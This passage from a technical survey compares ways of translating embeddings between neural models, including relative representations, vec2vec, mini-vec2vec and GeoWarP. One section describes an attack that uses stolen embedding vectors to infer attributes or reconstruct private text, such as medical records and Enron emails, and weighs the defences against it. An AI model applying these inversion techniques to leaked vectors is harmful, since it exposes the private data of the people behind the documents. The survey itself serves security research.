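|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet → small vision transformer | 56.7 | 78.6 | 81.6 |
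| Base vision transformer → RexNet | 77.7 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| French → English | 68.6 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| Chinese → English | 81.2 | 86.9 | 88.4 |

The two methods differed most on small language models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma. The task was to take one model's relative vector for a sentence and find the same sentence among another model's vectors. The old method succeeded 0.3% to 9.9% of the time and the new one 82% to 96%. All 3,300 sentences came from templates, so the result may not hold for ordinary text.

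Neither change works well alone. Learned anchors with cosine similarity were about as accurate as random ones, and whitening with random anchors was often less accurate than the original method. Svendsen and colleagues suggest that some random anchors lie close to the mean, where small errors have a large effect on the whitened similarity.

The comparison gives the new method more information than the old one. The old method's 300 random anchors use 300 paired inputs, while the new method's 300 anchors are averages over a larger set, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 levelled off only at about 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. With thousands of pairs one could also fit a direct map, but Svendsen and colleagues do not compare their method with one. The new method's clearest advantage over a direct map is that a classifier can be used with a new model without fitting a map between the two.

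*ReLATE* also learns its anchors, but compares them with each token's vector before combining the tokens into one description. The anchors can therefore determine which parts of an input contribute most to each similarity.

### What the pairs supply

Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), treats known pairs of corresponding points as the common basis of these methods. Some methods, such as relative representations, use the pairs to convert each space separately into shared coordinates, while others use them to fit a map between two particular spaces. The thesis extends the idea to brain scans, where different people's responses to the same stimuli can be aligned in a similar way.

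The pairs identify correspondences that the distances don't determine, such as which of B's two animals corresponds to A's cat. They also ensure that each number in a relative representation has the same meaning in both models. If B listed the truck first and the cat second, its dog would be [−0.894, 0.6], and a decoder trained on A would decode it incorrectly even though the two geometries are identical.

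Anchor pairs also define which inputs should count as equivalent. Whoever chooses the anchors for an English and a Spanish model decides whether a review should correspond to its translation or to another review with the same rating, because the geometry of the two models does not establish this.

The anchor pairs supply only a few hundred reference points and cannot create a similarity that the models lack. A new input will have a similar relative representation in both models only if both place it at similar angles to those anchors. Zero-shot stitching is therefore better evidence of shared geometry than stitching with a layer trained on labels, which can connect a colour to a digit. However, success on a task shows only as much similarity as the task requires. The two vision transformers' classifiers were largely interchangeable, yet matching individual images between the models mostly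 failed.

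## Translation without paired examples by adversarial training: vec2vec

Every translation method described so far needs some known pairs, even if only the 15 that Cannistraci and colleagues started from. A translator can also learn without pairs, from the overall shapes of the two clouds of vectors. In adversarial training, it learns to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's. Researchers first used this approach to translate single words between languages, and vec2vec extends it to embeddings of whole texts.

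### Word translation without a dictionary

A word embedding is a vector that a model learns for a word from the words that usually appear around it. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues observed that word embeddings trained separately on different languages have similar arrangements, so a linear map can send the embeddings of many words close to those of their translations. They fitted this map using paired data, a list of known translations.

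In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) aligned word vectors from two languages without a list of translated word pairs. Their method first learns a linear map W from, say, the Spanish vectors to the English ones. It trains a discriminator, a small classifier, to distinguish mapped Spanish vectors from real English ones, while adjusting W to make the discriminator fail. Once the two sets of vectors roughly overlap, the method finds Spanish and English words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats these pairs as a dictionary, and refits W by Procrustes.

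Nearest neighbours are unreliable in high-dimensional spaces because a few vectors, known as hubs, are close to a great many others. Conneau and colleagues therefore score a possible translation y of a word x by

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(xW, y) = 2\cos(xW, y) - r(xW) - r(y),$$

where r is a vector's average cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r, so it must be unusually close to x to be chosen. The full method translated up to 83.3% of words correctly from Spanish to English, about as well as methods that use a dictionary. It also worked for English and Esperanto.

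Problems with the adversarial step soon emerged. *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (Hoshen and Wolf, 2018) describes it as slow to train and sensitive to its settings. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) reports that it often failed outside the favourable conditions of the early tests, which used closely related languages or comparable collections of text. The title of *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) indicates that alignment can be difficult even within a single language.

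### From words to whole texts

Vocabularies are finite, and two languages have words for mostly the same things. Most word vectors in one set therefore have a true partner in the other, such as "cat" in English and "gato" in Spanish, and the task is to find it. The number of possible texts is unlimited, and two collections of documents may have no text in common, so a translator for text embeddings has to produce the vector that the target model would have given to an unseen text.

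*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) poses this problem from an attacker's point of view. The attacker has stolen vectors $u_i = M_1(d_i)$, where the documents $d_i$ are unknown. They can't run the encoder $M_1$ (the model that produced the embeddings) and don't know its design or training data. They know only something general about the documents, such as that they are English text, but they can run another encoder, $M_2$, as often as they like. The goal is a function $F$ for which $F(u_i)$ is close to $M_2(d_i)$. Tools that extract information from $M_2$'s embeddings may then work on the translated vectors.

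### The parts of vec2vec

The translator in vec2vec consists of five small networks. Each encoder has an input adapter, $A_1$ or $A_2$, that maps its vectors into a shared latent space. A shared backbone T processes the result, and an output adapter, $B_1$ or $B_2$, maps it back to one of the two encoders' spaces. Combining these parts in different ways gives four functions. For a vector x from the first encoder and a vector y from the second, they are

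$$\begin{aligned} F_1(x) &= B_2(T(A_1(x))), & R_1(x) &= B_1(T(A_1(x))), \\ F_2(y) &= B_1(T(A_2(y))), & R_2(y) &= B_2(T(A_2(y))). \end{aligned}$$

$F_1$ translates from the first encoder's space to the second's, and $F_2$ translates back. $R_1$ and $R_2$ send a vector through the shared space and return it to the space it came from. All the parts are multilayer networks with nonlinear units, so vec2vec can learn more complicated maps than the linear ones used for word embeddings.

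Training also requires four discriminators. Two of them, one in each encoder's space, learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. The other two operate in the shared space, where training against them pushes the two encoders' vectors to become indistinguishable. If the vectors also align correctly, both encoders' vectors for the same text end up at nearly the same point.

### What each loss contributes

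Let p and q be the distributions of embeddings from $M_1$ and $M_2$. The standard adversarial loss for the translator $F_1$ and a discriminator D in the target space is

$$L_{\text{GAN}}(D, F_1) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log(1 - D(F_1(x)))],$$

where D(v) is the probability that D assigns to v being genuine. The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise this value, and the translator adjusts its own to lower it. The complete adversarial loss adds up four such terms, one for each discriminator.

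A translator can fool a discriminator with incorrect translations. In the cat, dog and truck example, it could send A's cat to B's truck, A's dog to B's cat and A's truck to B's dog. The outputs would be exactly B's three vectors, so no discriminator could detect the error. Jha and colleagues therefore add three more losses.

The reconstruction loss requires a vector to survive the trip through the shared space and back to its own:

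$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\|R_1(x) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\|R_2(y) - y\|^2.$$

This discourages the adapters from discarding information. The cycle-consistency loss requires the same of a full translation into the other encoder's space and back:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\|F_1(F_2(y)) - y\|^2.$$

It penalizes a translator that sends many different texts to the same vector, because no reverse translation could separate them again. But it doesn't penalize the wrong translator above, because $F_2$ can undo the mix-up.

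Vector space preservation, the third loss, catches this mistake by comparing similarities before and after translation. For batches of B vectors from each encoder,

$$L_{\text{VSP}} = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\left[(x_i \cdot x_j - F_1(x_i) \cdot F_1(x_j))^2 + (y_i \cdot y_j - F_2(y_i) \cdot F_2(y_j))^2\right].$$

A's cat and dog have a dot product of 3. The wrong translator sends them to B's truck and cat, whose dot product is −8, so this pair alone adds $11^2 = 121$ to the sum. The formula printed in the paper differs slightly in that it compares the translations of one encoder's batch with the other encoder's own vectors, which come from different texts. Minimizing that formula as printed would push all pairs of translated vectors towards the same average similarity, so Jha and colleagues presumably meant the version above.

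The translator minimizes the adversarial loss plus a weighted sum of the other three. Together, the four losses can't rule out the mirror-image map from the first section, which swaps only the cat and the dog. The method relies on large sets of real embeddings being too irregular to allow such swaps.

### What the ablations establish

Jha and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and retrained to test how much each one matters. The table shows results for translating from GTE to GTR, two text encoders described below. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translated vectors whose nearest neighbour in the target space is the correct one. Mean rank is the average position of the correct vector when all 8,192 candidates are sorted by similarity to the translation, so 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance.

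| Version | Cosine similarity to true vector | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vec2vec | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| Without vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
| Without cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| Without the discriminators in the shared space | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |
| Without either cycle consistency or vector space preservation | 0.47 | 0% | 3,365 |
| Without tuned hyperparameters | 0.50 | 0% | 4,012 |

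Every change reduced the method's performance almost to chance. Jha and colleagues conclude that each component is critical, but the ablations don't cover the reconstruction loss or the discriminators applied to finished translations. The last row also makes the others harder to interpret, because the full method fails too when its settings, such as the loss weights, are not tuned. Removing a loss may therefore cause failure only because the remaining settings are no longer well tuned. The full method also often fails from an unlucky random start, so it would take many failed runs to be confident that the missing component was responsible.

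### Results on general text

The main experiments used Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers drawn from Wikipedia. For each pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues took two non-overlapping sets of one million short passages and embedded one set with each encoder. Training a translator took one to seven days, depending on the GPU and the pair of encoders. They tested each translator on 65,536 other passages, in groups of 8,192.

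Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on six main encoders. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on BERT, an early transformer for text. Granite is built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and GTR on a different transformer called T5. The sixth, CLIP, is the image-text model from earlier sections. The baseline for comparison leaves the source's vectors unchanged. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for some of the pairs. The last column refers to a later test on hospital records.

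| Source → target | Cosine similarity | Top-1 | Top-1, untranslated | Top-1, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella → GTE (both BERT) | 0.92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GTE → E5 (both BERT) | 0.87 | 99 | 100 | 54 |
| Stella → GTR | 0.82 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Granite → GTR | 0.80 | 99 | 0 | 60 |
| Granite → GTE | 0.87 | 95 | 0 | 8 |
| GTE → GTR | 0.75 | 91 | 0 | 12 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.74 | 82 | 0 | 1 |

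Excluding CLIP, translations between encoders with different backbones had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.87 with the true vectors and a top-1 accuracy of 82% to 100%. The untranslated vectors had a top-1 accuracy of 0% on these pairs, so the translators had learned a real correspondence from unpaired data, which is the paper's most important result.

The highest cosine similarity in the results tables is 0.92, for Stella into GTE, though the introduction gives a maximum of 0.96. But Stella's untranslated vectors already identify the right passage 100% of the time, and the untranslated baseline scores 99% or 100% for every pairing among the three BERT-based encoders. This is likely because the three belong to one lineage and have kept much of the coordinate system of the BERT model they started from. Translation brings their vectors closer to the target's, raising the cosine from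 0.56 to 0.92 for Stella into GTE, but it can't improve the matching.

As with the sentences translated through anchors, a high cosine similarity alone doesn't show that a translation works. Jha and colleagues also tried optimal transport, a family of methods that match two sets of points at the lowest total cost. They made the task easier by giving these methods both encoders' vectors for the same passages, so a perfect matching existed. For GTR into E5, the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the true ones, the same as vec2vec's, but optimal transport's top-1 accuracy was 0%, compared with 84% for vec2vec. Vectors in these spaces tend to point in similar directions, so even a rough average of many of them has a high cosine similarity with each one.

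Training also works with fewer vectors from the unknown encoder, though an attacker still needs a fairly large stolen database. With one million GTR vectors, top-1 accuracy from GTE to GTR was 92% using one million GTE vectors, 81% using 50,000, and 1% using 10,000. Even with 10,000, the mean rank of 1,462 was better than chance.

### Medical records and CLIP

The translators were trained on Wikipedia-like passages, and Jha and colleagues tested them on 800 tweets and 8,192 hospital records. For encoders with different backbones, top-1 accuracy was 53% to 100% on the tweets. On the hospital records, it was 1% to 60%, and below 30% for 11 of the 14 pairs. The tweet test was easier in one respect, because it had about a tenth as many candidates to choose from.

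Average cosine similarity barely reflected this drop. For translation from Granite to GTE, it was 0.85 on both tweets and medical records, while top-1 accuracy was 95% on tweets and 8% on records. The records are probably so similar that a small translation error makes another patient's record the nearest neighbour. Consistent with this, optimal transport produced vectors for the records that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the true GTE vectors, even though it matched none of them correctly.

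For the BERT-based encoders, translating the vectors of medical records often made matching less accurate. Comparing E5's untranslated vectors with GTE's identified the right record 98% of the time, but only 60% of the time after translation. From E5 to Stella, accuracy fell from 86% to 46%. The translators had apparently adapted to their training passages and disrupted an existing correspondence between the encoders.

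Results with CLIP were much weaker, even on the original kind of text. Jha and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder, so both embeddings were still of text, but CLIP was trained to match text with images. Translating into CLIP's space gave a top-1 accuracy between 0% and 35%, and translating out of it between 0% and 72%. Accuracy was lowest with GTE and E5, never exceeding 1% in either direction. vec2vec's mean rank was always better than optimal transport's, though sometimes only slightly.

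### What translated vectors reveal

To test what an attacker could learn about a document from its stolen vector, Jha and colleagues first tried to infer the document's attributes. They embedded a list of labels, such as disease names, with the known encoder $M_2$ and picked the labels closest to each translated vector. This method doesn't require training a classifier.

For tweets, the method chose one of 19 topics. Averaged over the 14 pairs with different backbones, it was right 30% of the time after translation and 11% without translation. Real embeddings from the target encoder did no better, at 24% to 34%, so the low accuracy is due more to this simple way of classifying tweets than to vec2vec.

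For each medical record, the method chose 10 of 2,673 disease descriptions and succeeded if at least one applied to the patient. Over the same 14 pairs, it succeeded 20% of the time on average, compared with 9% for untranslated vectors. Real embeddings scored 76% to 100%, so translation lost most of the medical information. Jha and colleagues note that translation preserved some concepts absent from the training text, such as "alveolar periostitis", a dental condition. They take this as evidence that the shared latent space is universal.

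For all six pairings of BERT-based encoders, the untranslated vectors revealed more about the medical records than the translated ones did. From GTE to E5, for example, the untranslated vectors gave a correct disease 63% of the time and the translated vectors only 37%. This partly limits the danger of the new method, but an attacker who happens to choose an encoder related to the hidden one may be able to read the stolen vectors without translating them.

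Jha and colleagues also tried to recover the text of 50 public emails from the defunct energy company Enron from their translated embeddings. They used an inversion method that generates text to match a given embedding and doesn't need separate training for each encoder. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original email. For the best pairs of encoders, it classified up to 80% of the reconstructions as leaking information.

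These reconstructions differ greatly from the original emails. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became a garbled line about emails discussing an Enron employee's complaint to the public. An expense report awaiting approval became an "upcoming expense statement". Some reconstructions contained names of people or companies, and others referred to outages or lunch orders. Asking about "any" leaked information is a lenient test, since a vague sentence about company business could be partly right about many of the emails. Giving the judge reconstructions of the wrong emails would show how often this happens.

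The experiments also give the attacker an advantage that a real one may not have. Each translator learned from up to a million vectors that the hidden encoder had produced for Wikipedia-like text. Someone who stole only a hospital's database would have no such vectors, so they would have to train on the hospital's own embeddings and guess what text to give the known encoder. The medical results show how well a translator works on documents unlike its training text, but they don't directly measure how well that attack would work.

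### Later attacks and defences

Attackers who have even a few pairs, or who know the encoder, don't need vec2vec. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that let language models search document collections, describes an attack that starts from a small number of leaked documents with their embeddings and can then be used against a system the attacker can't query. For images, the attack in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) fits an ordinary least-squares map from paired samples, which takes one calculation instead of days of training. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tested inversion on embedding services from OpenAI and Mistral and found that their vectors preserve more information than expected.

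The simplest defence adds random noise to the vectors. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), more than a little noise makes the database's search results worse, so it is hard to gain much privacy this way. Another proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number, but this has no practical effect because an attacker can rescale each vector to length one.

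A secret rotation is harder to undo, and searches still work because it leaves all similarities between embeddings unchanged. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this on 500 embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but still stored. Before rotation, Vec2Text, an inversion method for known encoders, reconstructed the texts with a ROUGE-L score of 0.207, which measures overlap with the original wording. Rotation reduced the score to 0.073. But the server has to keep the rotation matrix, and an attacker who found it in the configuration files could reverse the rotation and score 0.215.

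Unpaired translation could threaten this defence even if the matrix stayed secret. Rotating a database preserves the similarities between its vectors, so vec2vec could in principle learn to translate from the rotated space as it does from any other unknown latent space.

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) proposes STEER, which applies a learned transformation to embeddings before search. It reduced Vec2Text's ROUGE-L score from 77 to about 20 out of 100, while the share of relevant documents among the top 300 results fell by only about one percentage point. As with rotation, a low score for a standard inversion tool doesn't prove the information is gone. Searches with the transformed vectors still find nearly the same relevant documents, so the vectors must retain much of their structure, and an attacker might learn to translate them.

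*Ghost Vectors* recommends encrypting vectors with a key that the system regularly replaces and destroys. Once the key is gone, no one can recover the old vectors. This protects deleted data, but a database generally still needs usable vectors for the documents it searches.

### How often training succeeds

Adversarial training is unstable because the translator and the discriminators keep changing in response to each other. Jha and colleagues therefore trained each translator from several random starts and kept the best one. In a separate test of how often training works, 14 of 15 runs on encoders with the same backbone reached 80% top-1 accuracy. Only 3 of 15 did so when the backbones differed, which is the case where translation is needed.

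Keeping the best run doesn't invalidate the main result. A random guess among 8,192 candidates is right about 0.01% of the time, so no realistic number of attempts would produce 90% accuracy by luck. The successful runs show that a translation can be learned without pairs, but not that a given attempt is likely to find one. If each run has a 20% chance of success, five runs produce at least one good translator with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

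An attacker would also have to recognize the good run without the true pairs needed to measure top-1 accuracy. Conneau and colleagues had a criterion for choosing among word translators without a dictionary, and something similar might work for texts. Without such a criterion, average performance is a better guide than the best run to what the method can reliably do.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues measured this average in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (October 2026). They retrained vec2vec on ten pairs of the same text encoders, again using Natural Questions, and averaged over five random seeds instead of keeping the best. They report FOSCTTM, the average fraction of candidates that lie closer to the translation than the true match does, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

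| Source → target | FOSCTTM | Mean rank out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Stella → GTE (both BERT) | 0.14 | 1,143 |
| GTE → E5 (both BERT) | 0.29 | 2,345 |
| Stella → E5 (both BERT) | 0.31 | 2,538 |
| Granite → GTR | 0.41 | 3,335 |
| Granite → GTE | 0.42 | 3,449 |
| Granite → Stella | 0.49 | 3,994 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.49 | 4,000 |
| Granite → E5 | 0.51 | 4,186 |
| GTR → Stella | 0.52 | 4,226 |
| GTR → GTE | 0.53 | 4,333 |

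Five of the ten pairs were at or near chance. For Granite into Stella, the mean rank was 3,994, compared with the 1.05 Jha and colleagues reported for their best run. The three pairs of BERT-based encoders did best, but their results were still poor given that their untranslated vectors had matched almost perfectly in the original tests.

The averages probably combine a few good runs with many failures. If a successful run scores 0 and a failed one 0.5, the original success rate of 3 in 15 for different backbones would give an average of 0.40. The seven such pairs in the new test average 0.48, which implies that fewer runs succeeded. Schnaus and colleagues trained on 250,000 passages per encoder instead of a million, which may explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the original data experiment 100,000 vectors from one encoder were enough for 85% accuracy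 when the other supplied a million. Differences in tuning could also matter, since vec2vec did so badly without it.

On the same ten pairs, two methods that don't use adversarial training, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) and Schnaus and colleagues' own GeoWarP, both had average FOSCTTM scores below 0.001, so the embeddings themselves were not the obstacle.

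## Translation without paired examples by matching geometry

Mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP use no discriminators, and they succeeded on the text encoders where retrained copies of vec2vec mostly failed. They first guess which parts of one cloud of vectors correspond to which parts of the other, using only the similarities within each cloud. They then fit a rotation to that guess, use the rotated vectors to make a better guess, and repeat. Researchers developed most of these steps on word vectors in 2018.

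### Guessing a dictionary from word vectors

A word's similarities to the other words in its language can be used to find its translation. In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre sort each word's similarities by size, so that lists from two languages can be compared without knowing which words correspond. If the two languages' vectors differed only by a rotation, a word and its translation would have identical lists. Real languages differ by much more than a rotation, and for English and Italian, matching the lists gave a dictionary that was only 0.52% correct.

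Even this dictionary was good enough to start from. Artetxe and colleagues fit a Procrustes rotation to it, build a new dictionary from the rotated vectors' nearest neighbours, and repeat. In the early rounds they ignore a random 90% of the similarities, which helps the process escape bad dictionaries. All ten runs on English and Italian succeeded, with an average accuracy of 48%, while Conneau and colleagues' adversarial code succeeded in three of ten. On English and Finnish, their method averaged 33%, and the adversarial methods never reached 2%.

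Another approach uses optimal transport, which matches the two sets of words so as to minimize a total over the matched pairs. Distances between points in the two spaces are meaningless if the spaces have different coordinates, so minimizing total distance, though a natural choice, can give the wrong matching. In the example of the cat, the dog and the truck, the correct matching between models A and B has a total squared distance of 52. The matching with the smallest total, 28, pairs A's cat with B's dog, A's dog with B's truck and A's truck with B's cat.

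Gromov-Wasserstein matching avoids this problem by comparing distances within one space to distances within the other. If i corresponds to j and k corresponds to l, then i should be about as far from k as j is from l. The method minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (C_{ik} - C'_{jl})^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl},$$

where $C_{ik}$ is the distance between points i and k in the first space, $C'_{jl}$ is the distance between j and l in the second, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight with which the solution matches i to j. The correct matching in the example now costs zero. So does the mirror-image matching that swaps the cat and the dog.

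This problem is much harder than ordinary optimal transport because the cost of each match depends on all the others. If the matching must be one-to-one, it becomes the quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard. In *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found approximate solutions by solving a series of ordinary transport problems. They could match up to 20,000 words per language this way on a personal computer, and used a Procrustes rotation to translate the rest.

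From English to Spanish, the method translated 81.7% of words correctly, the same as the adversarial method, and took 37 minutes instead of 957 on the same processor. It did worse on less similar languages. It scored 43.7% from Russian to English, where the adversarial method scored 61.4%, and 18% on English and Finnish, where the method of Artetxe and colleagues scored 33%.

### Fitting the matching and the rotation together

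Wasserstein Procrustes looks for a matching and a rotation at the same time:

$$\min_{Q,\,P} \|XQ - PY\|^2,$$

where Q is orthogonal and P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of Y. Each half of the problem is easy once the other is solved. With a known matching, Procrustes gives the best rotation, and with a known rotation, an ordinary assignment algorithm gives the best matching. The obvious strategy is to alternate between the two, but it can get stuck.

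In the example, the procedure starts with no rotation, and the matching with the lowest objective value, 28, is wrong. The best rotation for that matching turns A's points by about 47 degrees and lowers the value to 16.6. The same matching still has the lowest value after this rotation, so the procedure stops without finding the correct solution, which has a value of zero.

Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, find a better starting point for the alternating procedure by first solving an easier problem. They drop the rotation and look for a matching that preserves the similarities between words within each language, and they let each word match several others in fractions that add up to one. This relaxed problem is convex, so it has no bad local solutions. Its solution is often a poor dictionary, but it provides an initial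 rotation.

To test this, Grave and colleagues trained pairs of word-embedding models on English text, so they knew the true matches. From a random start, the procedure matched 70% of words between two models that differed only in their random seeds, and 39% when the models also used different amounts of surrounding text to learn each word. Starting from the relaxed solution raised these figures to 100% and 98.7%. In English-to-Spanish word translation, after the usual refinement, the procedure scored about 83%, the same as a rotation fitted to a real dictionary. For English to Russian, it scored 43.7%, compared with 51.3% for the dictionary method.

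### How mini-vec2vec finds landmarks

All these methods rely on most words having a counterpart in the other language. Individual texts usually have no counterpart, so Dar matches clusters of texts instead. Two large samples of search queries and encyclopedia passages will both contain groups about sport or medicine, even if they share no passages.

Mini-vec2vec first subtracts the average vector from each cloud and rescales every vector to length one. According to Dar, the average makes up roughly 30% to 70% of each vector's length, so without this step all the vectors would look rather alike. The method then sorts each cloud into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each vector with the nearest cluster centre. It computes the cosine similarities between the centres in each space and looks for the permutation $\pi$ of the clusters that maximizes

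$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)}.$$

The sum is largest when pairs of similar clusters in one space line up with pairs of similar clusters in the other. Maximizing it is again a quadratic assignment problem, but with 20 points instead of thousands.

An example with made-up numbers uses three clusters from each space. In model A, the clusters are about sport, cooking and medicine. The similarity is 0.5 between sport and medicine, 0.3 between cooking and medicine, and 0.1 between sport and cooking. Model B has clusters P, Q and R, whose topics are unknown. The similarity is 0.48 between Q and R, 0.28 between P and Q, and 0.12 between P and R. For each of the six possible matchings, we multiply the similarity of each pair of clusters in A by the similarity of the matched pair in B and add the three products.

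| Sport | Cooking | Medicine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | P | Q | 0.336 |
| Q | P | R | 0.304 |
| P | R | Q | 0.296 |
| P | Q | R | 0.232 |
| Q | R | P | 0.224 |
| R | Q | P | 0.192 |

The full formula counts each pair twice and adds a constant for each cluster's similarity to itself, but neither changes how the matchings rank. In the best matching, sport goes with R, cooking with P and medicine with Q. The term for sport and medicine is then 0.5 × 0.48.

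The second-best matching, which swaps sport and medicine, scores only slightly lower. A somewhat different clustering could reverse the order. If sport and medicine were equally similar to cooking, the two matchings would tie.

Twenty clusters can be matched in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways, too many to check. Dar uses a local search that starts from some matching and swaps pairs of clusters as long as the score improves. The search can end at a poor matching, so he runs it 30 times and keeps the best result. K-means also depends on random choices, so he repeats both the clustering and the search 30 times. Some of the 30 resulting matchings will contain mistakes, but the method uses them all so that the correct matches outweigh the errors.

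### From landmarks to a map

The matched centres can serve as anchors without any paired examples. Mini-vec2vec represents each vector by its cosine similarities to all the centres in its own space, listed in the matched order. With 30 runs of 20 clusters, this gives a relative representation of 600 numbers that can be compared between the two models.

For each vector in A, the method finds the 50 vectors in B with the most similar relative representations and averages them. The vector and this average form a pseudo-pair, a guess at a true pair. The guess is crude because the average blends 50 passages on related subjects, but Procrustes fits a single rotation to tens of thousands of pseudo-pairs, so many of their errors cancel.

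Mini-vec2vec then uses the rotation to find better pseudo-pairs. It maps 10,000 randomly chosen vectors into B's space, pairs each with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours there, and fits a new rotation to these pairs. To smooth out noise, it replaces the current map with the average of the old and new ones. It repeats these steps up to 100 times. Finally, it makes one correction based on 500 clusters.

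The final map is an average, so it is linear but not exactly a rotation. For example, the average of no rotation and a 90-degree rotation sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which is about 30% shorter. The two maps become more alike as the process converges, so the distortion should be small by the end.

### Results and failures of mini-vec2vec

Dar tested mini-vec2vec on the five text encoders that Jha and colleagues had used, but not on CLIP. He took 60,000 passages from Natural Questions, held out 8,192 for testing and divided the rest between the two encoders, so each supplied about 26,000 training vectors. Averaged over three runs, top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 20 ordered pairs of encoders, and the mean rank was never above 1.10. The best vec2vec runs had reached accuracies of 0.82 to 1.00. Each mini-vec2vec run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec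 had needed one to seven days on a GPU and up to a million vectors from each encoder.

These results imply that an attacker would need far fewer stolen vectors than the previous section suggested and almost no computation, and could expect most attempts to work. But Dar measured only how well the translated vectors matched the right passages, on the same kind of text used to fit the map. He didn't test medical records or try to reconstruct documents.

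The results also show that vec2vec's nonlinear networks were unnecessary for this task, since a nearly orthogonal map finds the right passage almost every time after centring and rescaling. This doesn't mean the encoders are exact rotations of each other. From GTE to GTR, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.52 with the true ones, yet 98% were closest to the correct passage's vector. Removing the shared average makes unrelated vectors less similar, so a modest similarity is enough to identify the right match.

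Only the GTR and GTE pair caused trouble. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on a worse solution, so Dar used 30 for this pair. Translation from GTR to GTE still failed occasionally, with a top-1 accuracy of about 90% and a mean rank of 5 to 10. When Schnaus and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the mean rank for this direction averaged 20.6, with a standard deviation of 36.5, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Dar could tell that 20 clusters were too few only because he had the true pairs to check against.

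### What GeoWarP changes

GeoWarP (geometric initialization and Wasserstein Procrustes), from Schnaus and colleagues, still matches clusters but replaces most of the other steps.

The most important change is a better solver for the assignment problem. GeoWarP takes a random batch of up to 10,000 vectors from each space, divides each batch into 30 clusters, and matches the cluster centres to maximize the CKA between them. Schnaus and colleagues prove that this is also a quadratic assignment problem, on similarity tables with their averages removed. They solve it with MPOpt, a solver from graph-matching research. On a benchmark of image and text classes, it found the provably best matching for problems with up to 40 points. As in mini-vec2vec, the process runs 30 times on different random batches.

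GeoWarP also turns the matched clusters into pseudo-pairs differently. If the rows of $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the cluster centres from run s and $P_s$ is the matching between them, it combines all S runs, with C clusters each, into one matrix,

$$M = \frac{1}{SC}\sum_s A_s^\top P_s B_s,$$

and scores a vector x from the first space against a vector y from the second by $xMy^\top$. The score is high if x and y are similar to the same matched centres. Instead of averaging 50 neighbours, GeoWarP then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total score, working in blocks of 10,000 vectors to keep the cost down. A one-to-one matching also prevents a few hub vectors from being paired with many others.

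The last stage is plain Wasserstein Procrustes. In each of 100 rounds, the method draws new batches, matches their points one-to-one under the current rotation, and fits a new rotation. The new rotation replaces the old one instead of being averaged with it, so the result is strictly orthogonal. If one space has more dimensions than the other, the map places the smaller space inside the larger one without distorting it.

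Schnaus and colleagues compared starting points, without refining them, on two problems. The first was translating between GTR and GTE, and the second was translating between DINOv2 (the image model from the stitching experiments) and the language model Qwen3-8B. The table gives the FOSCTTM, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Starting point | GTR and GTE | DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted similarities | 0.499 | 0.472 |
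| Gromov-Wasserstein on single vectors, random start | 0.455 | 0.432 |
| Cluster matching with mini-vec2vec's solver, 30 clusters | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| Cluster matching with GeoWarP's solver | 0.000 | 0.076 |

The methods for word vectors are close to chance on both problems, which supports Dar's decision to match clusters. The test of Gromov-Wasserstein matching was limited because it used only 1,024 samples, though a larger sample would have made the problem much harder to solve. The better solver accounts for most of GeoWarP's advantage on text. For images and text, refinement matters more. Starting from GeoWarP's pseudo-pairs, mini-vec2vec's refinement lowered the score from 0.076 to 0.046, and GeoWarP's refinement lowered it to 0.020.

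### Aligning images with text

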